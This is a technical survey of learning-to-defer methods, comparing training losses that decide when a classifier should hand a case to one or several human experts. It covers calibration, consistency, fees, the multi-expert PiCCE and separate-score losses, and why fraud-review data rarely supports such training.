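To compute expected calibration error, one sorts the test cases into bins by forecast and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and the share of its cases the expert got right, giving larger bins more weight. After Verma and Nalisnick clipped every value above 1 down to 1, the softmax system had an error of 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for their own method, described below. The 7.58% is hard to reconcile with the 39.4%. If that many forecasts were clipped to 1 and the expert was right at most 75% of the time, those images alone should add almost 10 percentage points to the error. The 7.58% may be an average over several training runs, or the calculation may treat the clipped values differently.

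Clipping keeps an estimate between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose the clipped estimate is 1, the expert's true accuracy is 0.90, the model's is 0.85 and the fee is 0.10. After subtracting the fee from the estimate, the system compares 0.90 with 0.85 and defers. With the expert's true accuracy, it would compare 0.80 with 0.85 and keep the case. Clipping also gives all the affected cases the same ê(x), so the system can no longer rank them by the expert's accuracy. Anyone reading the forecasts would see a large group of cases in which the expert supposedly never errs.

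In a second simulation, the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. The clipped softmax estimate had an error of 3.32%, against 1.68% for the new method. It did much better than in the first simulation, probably because an estimate of 1 was correct for most of the images. Using the raw score p as the forecast gave an error of 37.15%. Most of that error follows from the formula, because p should be 0.5 where the expert is always right, which is 50 points too low on about 70% of the images.

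Ordinary classifiers are often miscalibrated too, and engineers usually fix this after training with a simple adjustment fitted on held-out data. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to adjust the softmax deferral score like this, because its range is not that of a probability and it depends on all the other outputs.

### The one-vs-all loss

Their remedy is to stop making the outputs compete for a fixed total. The network still produces K class scores and a deferral score, but each score g goes separately through a sigmoid, q = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Each class output answers a yes-or-no question, whether the input belongs to that class. The deferral output answers whether the expert is right. With the usual logistic loss for each question, the total for an example with true label y and expert answer m is

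loss = −log q_y − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − q_k) − 1{m = y} · log q_⊥ − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − q_⊥)

The first two terms train the classes, and the last two train the deferral output. Averaged over the expert's answers at a fixed input, the deferral part is

−e(x) log q_⊥ − (1 − e(x)) log(1 − q_⊥)

Setting the derivative to zero gives e(x) / q_⊥ = (1 − e(x)) / (1 − q_⊥), so q_⊥ = e(x). The same calculation gives q_k = η_k for each class. The system defers when q_⊥ is at least as large as every q_k. This is the best rule, so this loss is also consistent. In the example with the fee, the two outputs would be 0.95 and 0.80, and one could subtract 0.10 from the first.

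The sigmoid keeps the output between 0 and 1 but does not guarantee that it is accurate. A badly trained network can still give 0.99 when the true probability is 0.75. Unlike with the softmax loss, however, every possible output corresponds to some value of e(x), so the estimate is always a valid probability.

One drawback of one-vs-all training is that the class outputs no longer have to add up to one, so a network might give three classes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Verma and Nalisnick therefore use only the largest class output to estimate a(x). They also warn that this training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

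Verma and Nalisnick tested both losses on 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The simulated expert was a second network that also received details such as the patient's age and sex, and it was right 74% of the time. They compared the distribution of predicted expert error with that of the true error using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the first distribution must be shifted to match the second. The distance was 26.72 for the softmax loss and 8.02 for the one-vs-all loss. A smaller distance does not prove that the forecast for each lesion was right, because it compares only the overall distributions.

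Better calibration did not reduce accuracy. On skin lesions, tweets and galaxy images, the one-vs-all system was about as accurate as its best competitor, or more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its lead was largest when it classified only 20% to 30% of the images itself and so had to choose them carefully.

### A softmax that treats deferral differently

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the problem comes from the symmetry of the original loss, not from the softmax. The loss treats the deferral output exactly like one more class, but the class probabilities must add up to one, while e(x) can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them. They prove that every loss built this way from a symmetric classification loss has an estimate of e(x) that can exceed 1, whether or not it uses a softmax. Any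 bounded estimate for such a loss is the unbounded one with its impossible values replaced, for example by clipping them to 1. A lower ceiling might be better, but choosing it would require already knowing e(x).

Their asymmetric softmax leaves deferral out of the class probabilities. Write u_k for the score of class k and u_⊥ for the deferral score. Then

q_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j), with the sum over classes only

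q_⊥ = exp(u_⊥) / (exp(u_⊥) + R)

where R is the sum of exp(u_j) over all classes except the top one. The class values add up to one, and q_⊥ lies between 0 and 1 whatever they are.

Using R in the denominator preserves the decision rule. The top class has the value exp(u_top) / (exp(u_top) + R), and deferral has the same formula with its own score in place of u_top. Since t / (t + R) rises with t, deferral has the larger probability exactly when it has the larger score. In the earlier three-class example, the ordinary softmax should give the top class 0.33 and deferral 0.44. The asymmetric version should give 0.6 and 0.8, which are the true accuracies.

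The training loss is −log q_y plus the same two deferral terms as in the one-vs-all loss. Cao and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent and that its minimiser recovers both the class probabilities and e(x). They also bound the excess error of the whole system and of the classifier working alone. Each bound is the square root of twice the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The second bound is useful when the expert is unavailable, because joint training without such a bound can leave a classifier that is poor on the cases it used to defer.

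They compared the losses on CIFAR-100, using a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes. They also used the hate-speech tweets and ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs that people classified.

| Data | Loss | Calibration error | System's error rate | Share the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 18.70% | 24.05% | 60.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-vs-all | 6.10% | 22.81% | 79.76% |
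| CIFAR-100 | Asymmetric softmax | 5.58% | 22.48% | 92.63% |
| Hate speech | Softmax | 3.95% | 8.65% | 70.19% |
| Hate speech | One-vs-all | 1.73% | 9.64% | 77.2% |
| Hate speech | Asymmetric softmax | 1.53% | 8.06% | 81.98% |
| ImageNet-16H | Softmax | 22.92% | 15.08% | 26.41% |
| ImageNet-16H | One-vs-all | 11.57% | 14.17% | 21.56% |
| ImageNet-16H | Asymmetric softmax | 8.13% | 12.59% | 39.48% |

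The asymmetric softmax had the lowest calibration error and error rate on all three, and deferred least. The last column matters most when the expert's time is limited. With deferral capped at 30% on ImageNet-16H, the asymmetric system's error rate was 40.85%, compared with 51.27% for the original softmax and 53.95% for one-vs-all. All three classifiers did badly on images they would have deferred without the cap.

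Symmetry explains why impossible estimates of e(x) can occur, but much of the original loss's poor calibration on these data seems to have another cause. Cao and colleagues also tried a symmetric one-vs-all loss, whose estimates can exceed 1. After clipping, its calibration error was 1.77% on the tweets and 11.68% on ImageNet-16H, almost the same as that of Verma and Nalisnick's version. On CIFAR-100 it was somewhat worse, at 7.47%.

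### What calibration leaves out

On the tweets, the one-vs-all loss had less than half the calibration error of the original softmax but made mistakes more often (9.64% against 8.65%). This is possible because a forecast can be calibrated without separating the cases where the expert does well from those where the expert does badly.

In the two-group example, forecasting 75% for every input gives an expected calibration error of zero but loses 7.5 points of accuracy. A forecast of 85% for group A and 65% for group B, where the expert's true accuracies are 95% and 55%, has a calibration error of 10% but loses no accuracy. The model's accuracy of 80% lies between the two forecasts, so the system sends group A to the expert and keeps group B. With a fee of 0.10, however, the system would wrongly keep group A too, because the forecast minus the fee is 0.75, below the model's 0.80, while the expert's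 true accuracy minus the fee is 0.85.

The training losses are stricter than the calibration error. The deferral terms of the one-vs-all loss are the log loss of the forecast of whether the expert is right, and log loss is lower when the forecast correctly separates the groups. The log loss averages 0.56 for the constant forecast, 0.48 for the forecast of 85% and 65%, and lower still for the true values. Reporting log loss alongside the calibration error would reveal a forecast that is calibrated but uninformative.

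### Why a fee during training causes underfitting

If the fee is known in advance, it might seem simpler to build it into the training loss, which the original softmax loss allows. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that this can badly damage the classifier. In the version they analyse, a fee c turns the softmax loss into

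loss = −log p_y − c · Σ_k log p_k − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

The middle term rewards the network for giving some probability to every class, including the wrong ones. Engineers sometimes use a small amount of this effect, called label smoothing, to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Here the amount of smoothing grows with the fee and the number of classes.

The effect is easiest to see on an input where the true class is certain and the expert is always wrong. With K classes, the loss is smallest when the true class has the value (1 + c) / (1 + Kc) and each of the others has c / (1 + Kc). For 100 classes:

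| Fee | True class | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

The true class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But at a fee of 0.50 its lead is only two percentage points, and a network trained on a limited sample can easily rank a wrong class higher. Narasimhan and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100, with a small network as the model and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee from 0 towards 1, the small network became much less accurate, even on its training images.

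Mozannar and Sontag's original loss is slightly tighter and adds the smoothing only on examples the expert gets wrong, but it can still underfit on those. Narasimhan and colleagues extended the one-vs-all loss to include a fee. The extended loss similarly treated wrong classes as partly right, and it also underfitted.

### Adding the fee after training

Both losses work well when the fee is zero, so Narasimhan and colleagues train without a fee and bring it in afterwards. Their first method, threshold correction, estimates a(x) and e(x) once and then defers when

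ê(x) − c > â(x)

The same two estimates work for every value of c. The excess error is at most (1 + c) times the average total error in the class probabilities, plus twice the average error in the estimate of e(x), so inaccurate probabilities limit the method. To improve the probabilities, the team combined an ordinary softmax for the classes with a one-vs-all output for deferral, because one-vs-all class estimates can be poor when there are many classes. The resulting loss closely resembles the later asymmetric softmax, except that its deferral output is a plain sigmoid that doesn't depend on the class scores.

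The second method freezes the classifier and trains only the rejector. The rejector produces a score r(x) and defers when it is positive. On each example, a mistake by the model pushes the score up, and the expert's mistake and the fee push it down. With the logistic loss, the best score satisfies

sigmoid(r(x)) = (1 − a(x)) / ((1 − a(x)) + (1 − e(x)) + c)

This value is above one half exactly when e(x) − a(x) > c. If the expert's accuracy is 0.95, the classifier's is 0.80 and the fee is 0.10, the value is 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57, so the system defers. The fee can no longer harm the classifier, but it is now part of the rejector's training, so changing it requires retraining the rejector. Another reason to train in two stages, given in an earlier abstract of *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, is that under the joint losses the deferral function may depend only weakly on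 the model's predictions.

Whether threshold correction or training a rejector works better depends on how well the model can estimate probabilities. In a synthetic test with 250 trials and fees from 0 to 0.50, a linear classifier was given one group of points arranged in concentric circles. It could not estimate the class probabilities reliably, and threshold correction did worse than training a rejector. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the models were neural networks and the experts had seen only some of the classes, threshold correction did slightly better.

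Both methods beat the joint losses at most fees, especially high ones. When fees are high, few cases are worth deferring, and the joint losses did significantly worse than the small network trained normally and used without deferral. When the expert had been trained on all classes, a rule based only on the model's confidence came close to the new methods, as expected if the expert is good everywhere. The main weakness of training in stages is that poor probabilities from the first-stage classifier lead to poor deferral. The second stage also adds errors of its own.

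### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues also keep the model and the expert fixed, but their rejector has a threshold that can be moved after training. They first imagine reweighting the data so that the model performs as well as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from the original data. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, each example's weight is proportional to exp(−loss / γ). The temperature γ controls how strongly the weights favour examples the model gets right. At γ = 0.5, an example the model gets right has a weight of 1, and one it gets wrong has a weight of 0.135.

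Doing the same for the expert gives a second reweighted version of the data. The ratio of the two densities at x is high where the model does better and low where the expert does better, so the system should defer when the ratio is low. Calculating it directly would require the true class probabilities and the expert's answer to the new case. The team instead trains a score s(x) on past examples, for instance with

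loss = exp(−model's loss / γ) · (s(x) − 1)² + exp(−expert's loss / γ) · (s(x) + 1)²

The model's successes pull the score towards +1 and the expert's successes pull it towards −1. If every error costs 1 and the temperature is very low, the best score is

s(x) = (a(x) − e(x)) / (a(x) + e(x))

Without a fee for deferring, the best rule is to defer when the score is zero or less. To defer fewer cases, one lowers this threshold, usually by scoring held-out cases and choosing the value that gives the desired deferral rate. Retraining is necessary only if the temperature changes.

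Moving the threshold is not exactly equivalent to changing the fee. When the expert's accuracy is 0.95 and the model's is 0.80, the score is −0.086. When the accuracies are 0.45 and 0.30, the score is −0.20. Deferring raises accuracy by 15 percentage points in both cases, but a threshold of −0.1 would send only the second to the expert. Using different temperatures for the model and the expert can make the rule exact for one chosen fee. For example, a temperature of 0.5 for the model, 0.4 for the expert and a suitable threshold put the boundary at e(x) − a(x) = 0.067. Soen and colleagues therefore prove consistency for one fee and one threshold at a time, and advise care in moving the threshold. Threshold correction does not have this restriction if its two probabilities are accurate.

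Their ImageNet test follows the dog-specialist experiment of Jitkrittum and colleagues. The expert's training data included 100%, 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures. The rejector was a small network that received only the model's predicted probabilities. The table gives the system's accuracy when it deferred a quarter of the pictures.

| Deferral rule | 100% of other pictures | 4% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
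| Random choice | 68.38% | 61.45% | 59.20% |
| Model's confidence | 70.01% | 63.69% | 62.94% |
| Older two-stage loss | 69.37% | 62.08% | 61.18% |
| Predicted confidence of the expert | 70.36% | 65.25% | 64.79% |
| Predicted difference in correctness | 70.17% | 66.12% | 65.42% |
| Density ratio | 70.17% | 66.46% | 65.93% |

The model alone was right 67.57% of the time. Every rule improved on that with the generally trained expert. With the dog specialists, whose overall accuracy was 43.07% and 34.10%, every rule did worse than never deferring, because the rules had to defer a quarter of the pictures, more than these experts could usefully take. The two right-hand columns therefore compare how much accuracy each rule lost by deferring at that rate. The density-ratio rule lost least, but it beat the predicted-difference rule by only 0.34 and 0.51 points, and the predicted-difference rule's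 results varied by about half a point between runs. The older two-stage loss was somewhat disadvantaged because the team trained it for a single deferral penalty of 0.05 and then moved its threshold.

The differences were larger on images of colon tissue. The expert had seen all the training images from three classes related to tumours but only 20% of those from the other classes. The model alone was about 85% accurate. When the system deferred a quarter of the images, the density-ratio rule raised accuracy to 87.05%, and the expert's predicted confidence did about as well, at 87.09%. The predicted difference, a close second on ImageNet, gave no improvement, at 84.94%. Soen and colleagues suspect that it overfitted. The density-ratio rule was also sensitive to how the team measured the losses in its weights. It reached 87.05% with a variant of the usual classification loss that is robust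 to wrong labels. With the measure used on ImageNet, based on the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, accuracy was 86.23% and varied much more between runs.

The version that matches the consistency proof counts only right and wrong answers and uses unequal temperatures. It did worse in practice. With the 4% specialist and a quarter of the pictures deferred, it reached at most 64.93%, against 66.46% for the version in the table. That count discards how confident the model and the expert were, and this information probably helps more than the consistency guarantee when examples are limited. All these rejectors learned from clean held-out data that resembled the test data. Soen and colleagues warn that accuracy could drop noticeably if the cases change after deployment.

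## Choosing among several experts by estimated loss

A system that can call on several experts must decide whether to ask one and, if so, which. Let the probability that expert j is right given the input x be e_j(x), for j = 1, ..., J. If every error has a loss of 1 and no expert charges a fee, the system should defer to the expert with the highest e_j(x) if that value is above a(x).

Experts may also differ in price. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give each expert a separate cost function. A natural choice for the cost of sending an example with input x and true label y to expert j is

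c_j(x, y) = α_j · 1{m_j ≠ y} + β_j

Here m_j is the expert's answer, β_j is the fee and α_j is the weight on the expert's errors. An error by the model costs 1. At a given input, expert j's expected loss is therefore

α_j · (1 − e_j(x)) + β_j

The system finds the expert with the lowest expected loss and defers if that loss is below 1 − a(x).

Suppose both weights are 1 and the model is right on 84% of scans of a certain kind, so its expected loss is 0.16. A senior radiologist is right on 96% of them and charges 0.10, for a total of 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. A junior colleague is right on 91% and charges 0.02, for a total of 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. The junior should read the scan, even though the senior is more accurate. If the junior were right on only 85% of such scans, the junior's total would be 0.17 and the senior should read it.

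Every error by a given expert is weighted equally in this cost. Mao and colleagues also allow other costs, so an expert's missed cancer could have a cost of 1 and a needless recall a cost of 0.05, but in their version the model's errors always have a cost of 1. Their guarantees for training assume that every c_j lies between 0 and 1, so an expert's weight and fee can add up to at most 1. The decision rule has no such limit, and in the radiologist example the cost of an error plus the fee is more than 1.

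### Why every expert has to label every example

To train a system with these costs, Mao and colleagues extend the softmax loss. With p_⊥j for the softmax value of deferring to expert j, one version is

loss = −log p_y − Σ_j (1 − c_j(x, y)) · log p_⊥j

The sum includes every expert on every example, so calculating it requires each expert's answer even on examples that the finished system would never send to that expert. When the cost is just the expert's error, a wrong answer has c_j = 1 and its term is zero. Leaving out a missing answer therefore has the same effect in training as marking it wrong.

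If every expert labels every example, 50,000 examples and 10 experts require 500,000 expert labels, in addition to the 50,000 true labels. At ten seconds per label, each expert would work for about 139 hours. An eleventh expert would have to label all 50,000 examples before joining.

Few data sets include every expert's label for every example. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone that 79 professional annotators had labelled. Only eight annotators had labelled every image, so those eight served as the experts. Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has answers from about 2,700 online workers to 10,000 small photographs. They kept workers who had labelled at least 200 photographs and filled in the missing answers. For a worker who had labelled only about 200, about 98% of the labels were filled in.

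### One-stage and two-stage training

In one-stage training, engineers train the classifier and the deferral scores together with a single loss. In two-stage training, they first train the classifier on the true labels and freeze it, then train a rejector that chooses between the classifier and the experts.

Two-stage training still needs every expert's answer on each second-stage example, but the second stage can use a smaller sample because the first needs no expert labels. With ten experts, a second-stage sample of 5,000 examples would take 50,000 expert labels instead of 500,000.

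In one-stage training, adding experts can make the model much worse. Freezing the model also prevents this, but the model can then no longer specialise in the cases the experts handle badly.

### How experts divide the softmax

Suppose there are no fees and every error costs 1. The multi-expert softmax loss then adds −log p_⊥j for each expert who was right. Averaged over the true label and the experts' answers at a fixed input, it is

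−Σ_k η_k log p_k − Σ_j e_j(x) log p_⊥j

As with one expert, each softmax value at the minimum is proportional to its weight. The class weights add up to 1 and the expert weights to Σe_j(x), so

p_k = η_k / (1 + Σe_j(x))    and    p_⊥j = e_j(x) / (1 + Σe_j(x))

The order of the values is correct, so the loss is consistent. But if five experts are each right 90% of the time, the divisor is 5.5. All the classes together receive 1/5.5, or about 18%, and each expert receives 16.4%. With twenty such experts, the classes together would receive about 5%.

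The differences between classes also shrink, as they do when the training loss includes a fee. Two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 have softmax values of 0.109 and 0.055 with five experts, and 0.032 and 0.016 with twenty.

To recover an expert's accuracy, one divides by whatever the experts have left for the classes:

e_j(x) = p_⊥j / (1 − Σ_i p_⊥i)

Every expert's estimate has the same denominator, so an error in one expert's score changes all the estimates. In the example with five experts, if training sets one expert's score 0.01 too high and the class scores 0.01 too low in total, the denominator falls from 0.182 to 0.172. The estimate for that expert rises from 90% to 101%, and the estimates for the other four rise to 95%, although their own scores have not changed.

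*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* confirmed this with four simulated experts on CIFAR-10. One always guessed at random, while the accuracy of the other three on half the classes increased from 20% to 95%. Under the softmax loss, the calibration error for the guessing expert rose with the others' accuracy, except for a dip at 80%. The one-vs-all loss, which gives each expert a separate sigmoid, modelled the guessing expert well throughout.

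As with a single expert, better calibration did not always mean better decisions. Another simulation from the same paper increased the number of equally accurate experts from 4 to 20. Calibration error stayed near 2% with the one-vs-all loss, compared with about 4.5% with the softmax loss. The one-vs-all system was also more accurate with up to 12 experts, but the softmax system was more accurate with 20.

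### Why more experts can weaken the classifier

Adding an expert can never make the best rule less accurate, because the rule can leave that expert unused, but Liu and colleagues found that it can make a trained system considerably less accurate. On ImageNet, they simulated specialists who were each right 88% of the time on five dog breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and who guessed on everything else. When the number of specialists rose from 4 to 20, the error rate rose from 42.74% to 48.00% for the softmax system and from 45.77% to 66.56% with the one-vs-all loss.

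Liu and colleagues attribute this to the growing divisor, 1 + Σe_j(x), which makes the correct class harder to pick out. That probably explains only part of the increase. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 120 are dogs, and on all the other pictures the specialists are almost never right, so the divisor stays close to 1. Sending every dog to the wrong specialist would add less than two points to the total error, because that specialist would still be right 75% of the time. Most of the increase therefore probably came from pictures that weren't of dogs.

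Montreuil and colleagues describe a second effect that could explain it. The softmax loss has one term for the true class and one for each correct expert, so an example that many experts get right influences training more. With twenty dog specialists, about fifteen are right on a typical dog, so that picture has about sixteen terms, while a picture of a teapot usually has one. Dogs make up 12% of the pictures but would supply about two thirds of the terms, so the other 880 classes would have less influence on what the network learns.

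Neither effect explains why the one-vs-all loss did even worse. Its class outputs have the same targets regardless of the number of experts, and each expert contributes to the loss whether right or wrong. But all the outputs depend on the same network. With twenty experts, much of the training goes into predicting which experts will be right, so the network probably learns less that is useful for classification.

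### Rewarding one correct expert

Liu and colleagues' remedy rewards only one expert per example. An obvious choice would be the expert with the highest current score, but then the loss jumps whenever a correct expert overtakes an incorrect one, and an optimiser cannot follow it. Their method, PiCCE (short for "pick the confident and correct expert"), first discards the experts who were wrong on the example. It then rewards the highest-scoring one that remains. In the softmax version,

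loss = −log p_y − log p_⊥j, where j is the highest-scoring correct expert

If every expert is wrong, the second term is zero. The divisor becomes 1 + V(x), where V(x) is the probability that at least one expert is right. The divisor can't exceed 2, so the classes together keep at least half the total, compared with 18% in the example with five experts.

The table gives the system's error rate with the original losses and with PiCCE. The CIFAR-100 experts were simulated, each specializing in two kinds of animal or plant, and the mouse-bone experts were the human annotators.

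| Data | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% | 45.77% | 42.41% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% | 66.56% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 18.48% | 18.32% | 19.46% | 19.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 21.13% | 18.11% | 22.91% | 18.63% |
| Mouse bone | 2 | 15.17% | 15.23% | 14.91% | 14.06% |
| Mouse bone | 8 | 16.72% | 13.35% | 16.72% | 13.03% |

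Adding experts always increased errors with the original losses but slightly reduced them with PiCCE, with a substantial gain on the mouse-bone images. PiCCE only partly fixed the problem on a set of colon images with two real pathologists and up to six simulated ones. As the number of experts rose from two to eight, the error rate of PiCCE's softmax version rose from 1.22% to 2.04%, compared with a rise from 1.32% to 3.35% for the original softmax.

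PiCCE can also choose the wrong expert. Its consistency proof assumes that adding the best expert to any group of other experts raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding anyone else would. Suppose that ten equally likely cases look identical to the system. Expert B is right on the first five, C on the last five, and A on three from each half. A is the best choice, with 60% accuracy. But either B or C is right on every case, and PiCCE's loss is lowest when those two share all the credit. The system would then send the cases to B or C, each of whom is right half the time.

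Even when the assumption holds, training can settle on the wrong ranking. Montreuil and colleagues built a test in which a specialist was the best choice on 15% of inputs. On those inputs, the specialist was right 75% of the time, a generalist 60%, and both 55%. If the specialist ranks first, it gets credit for 75% of these examples, leaving 5% for the generalist. The generalist gets credit for 60% if it ranks first, leaving 20% for the specialist. Training therefore reinforces whichever ranking it has adopted.

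In five runs, PiCCE never sent a case to the specialist on those inputs. The generalist was also more accurate on the other 85% of inputs, which probably gave it the early lead. PiCCE's system was right 84.3% of the time. The one-vs-all loss, the asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues, and Montreuil and colleagues' own loss all train each expert's score on all of that expert's answers. They reached 87.5%, close to the best possible 87.75%.

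### Separate scores for classes and experts

That proposal takes the experts out of the softmax altogether. An ordinary softmax gives the class probabilities p_k, and a separate sigmoid gives each expert an estimate u_j. The training loss is

loss = −log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − u_j) ]

The number λ sets the total weight on the experts. At the minimum, p_k = η_k and u_j = e_j(x), so the system can compare the largest p_k with the largest u_j directly. Narasimhan and colleagues' loss for a single expert has the same two parts.

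With this separation, adding an expert no longer shrinks the class probabilities, and each correct answer raises that expert's score without lowering the others'. The class probabilities also add up to one, unlike those from the one-vs-all loss. The asymmetric softmax has most of these properties, but its formula for each expert includes the class scores, so errors in the expert estimates also disturb the classifier. This interference grows with the number of experts.

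Montreuil and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with 8 to 32 simulated experts. The best expert was right on 70% of images. Each additional expert was one percentage point less accurate than the last and was right only when all the better ones were, so the additional experts were of no use.

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier alone, 8 experts | Classifier alone, 32 experts |
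|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE (softmax) | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Multi-expert softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

A classifier trained without experts reached about 91% accuracy, so only the system with separate scores benefited from having experts. PiCCE did not get worse as the number of experts grew, but it deferred over a third of the images to people less accurate than its own classifier. A system trained with a loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed in 2025 deferred every image and never learned to classify. That loss gives almost no training signal when the correct answers have little weight.

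The comparison slightly favours separate scores because their loss includes a weight on the experts, which the other losses don't have, and the team chose that weight using the same validation images on which it reports accuracy. The team also used these images to choose when to stop training.

The systems' accuracies were closer in tests with real experts. With twenty CIFAR-10H workers, the system with separate scores was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for one-vs-all and 95.3% for PiCCE. It classified 53% of the images itself, while one-vs-all classified 34% and PiCCE 40%. These results are only weak evidence about real people because the team had filled in so many of the workers' answers.

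On a forest cover data set, with five trained models as experts, the separate-score system reached 93.4% accuracy. A classifier trained without experts reached 92.9%, and no other deferral system exceeded 90.8%. But the classifier inside the separate-score system was right 94.1% of the time when it answered every case, so deferring 29% of cases lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The gain over the classifier trained without experts came from a better classifier, probably because training to predict the experts' mistakes improved the shared network. The result also shows that the experts still influence the classifier through this network, even though their scores are separate.

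The theoretical guarantees differ as well. Suppose training brings the loss within ε of its minimum. Mao and colleagues prove that, if the chosen family contains the best solution, the excess loss of the deferral decisions is at most √2 · (J + 1) · √ε, which is 2.8√ε for one expert and 15.6√ε for ten. When deferring adds no loss beyond the expert's error, Montreuil and colleagues reduce the factor multiplying √ε to √(2(J + 1)), or 4.7 for ten experts. For separate scores, they prove a factor of 2.8 for any number of experts, provided that each has a weight of at least one quarter. However, the loss then includes a term of that weight for each expert, so ten equally poor estimates add ten times as much to ε as one.

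Nobody has yet shown how well separate scores work on a problem like Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test. Montreuil and colleagues' real data sets had at most ten classes, but underfitting was most severe with 1,000 classes.

### What complete expert labels leave unsolved

The estimates contain errors even when every expert has answered every example, and choosing the highest of several estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose that ten experts are each right 75% of the time on some input and the model is right 80% of the time. If the estimates for the experts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points, the highest estimate will average 82.7%. The system will wrongly defer about 82% of the time, compared with 16% with only one such expert.

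Knowing every e_j(x) is also not enough to decide when to ask several experts and take a vote. If three experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Complete labels show how often experts err together, but the losses in this section don't use that information to choose a group.

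*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* describes a way to choose a group of experts when extra opinions are easy to get. The method uses held-out examples to set a cut-off on the experts' estimated accuracies, so that the group includes the best expert with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The group then votes, and its size varies from case to case. In a CIFAR-10 simulation with ten experts, these groups were right about 90% of the time when only one or two experts knew the class. A fixed group of the five highest-ranked experts was right less than 80% of the time, because the experts who didn't know the class could outvote those who did. When three or more experts knew the class, the two methods did equally well.

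All the one-expert rules also assume that the chosen expert is available, which may not be true when workloads are limited. If the best expert is unavailable, a system with separate scores can send the case to the expert with the next-highest estimate. PiCCE's scores are less useful here because the second-ranked expert gets credit only for examples that the first got wrong. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the second gets credit for 9% of the examples. When the first is unavailable, the system could easily keep a case that the second would probably have got right.

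## Fraud review, where one analyst sees each case

The training methods so far need every expert's answer on every training example. Fraud review rarely produces such data. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online merchant screens purchases. A model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system approves those below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Most of the others go to an analyst, who can approve the purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The merchant therefore has no human answer for most purchases, and usually only one analyst's answer for the rest.

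### Why the information may be missing

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses fraud review to argue that the data requirements of learning to defer are often unrealistic. Analysts hired to review perhaps 5% of purchases can't also label the other 95%, nor can they all review the same purchases. A team of nine that normally handles 900 alerts a day would get through only 100 if every analyst reviewed every alert.

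The analyst time needed for extra labels is hard to estimate because companies publish little about how their analysts work. *PixSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of instant-payment fraud, reports finding no public source for review times and assumes a median of six minutes. The average in the simulator is about 7.2 minutes, so a second opinion on 1,000 alerts would take about 120 hours. A deferral system would also need to know how accurate analysts are, and *PixSim* had to assume those figures too. Its simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of frauds that trick the victim into authorising the payment.

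Researchers have the same difficulty. When Alves, Sampaio and colleagues wrote *FiFAR* (2023), they knew of only two public collections of real decisions suitable for training a system with several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays, each with answers from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 online workers, who each labelled about 87.

Staff also come and go. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, argue that retraining for each change in the team takes expert labels that would be better used on new cases. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied a bank where 30 full-time credit officers decided whether to ease the terms of troubled loans. In one month, another 41 officers from other departments made 11% of the human decisions, but only about 80 each, which is a short record from which to learn where each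 officer is strong or weak.

Even a long record may misstate an expert's accuracy if that accuracy changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. An average over the whole morning would understate the early rate and overstate the late one.

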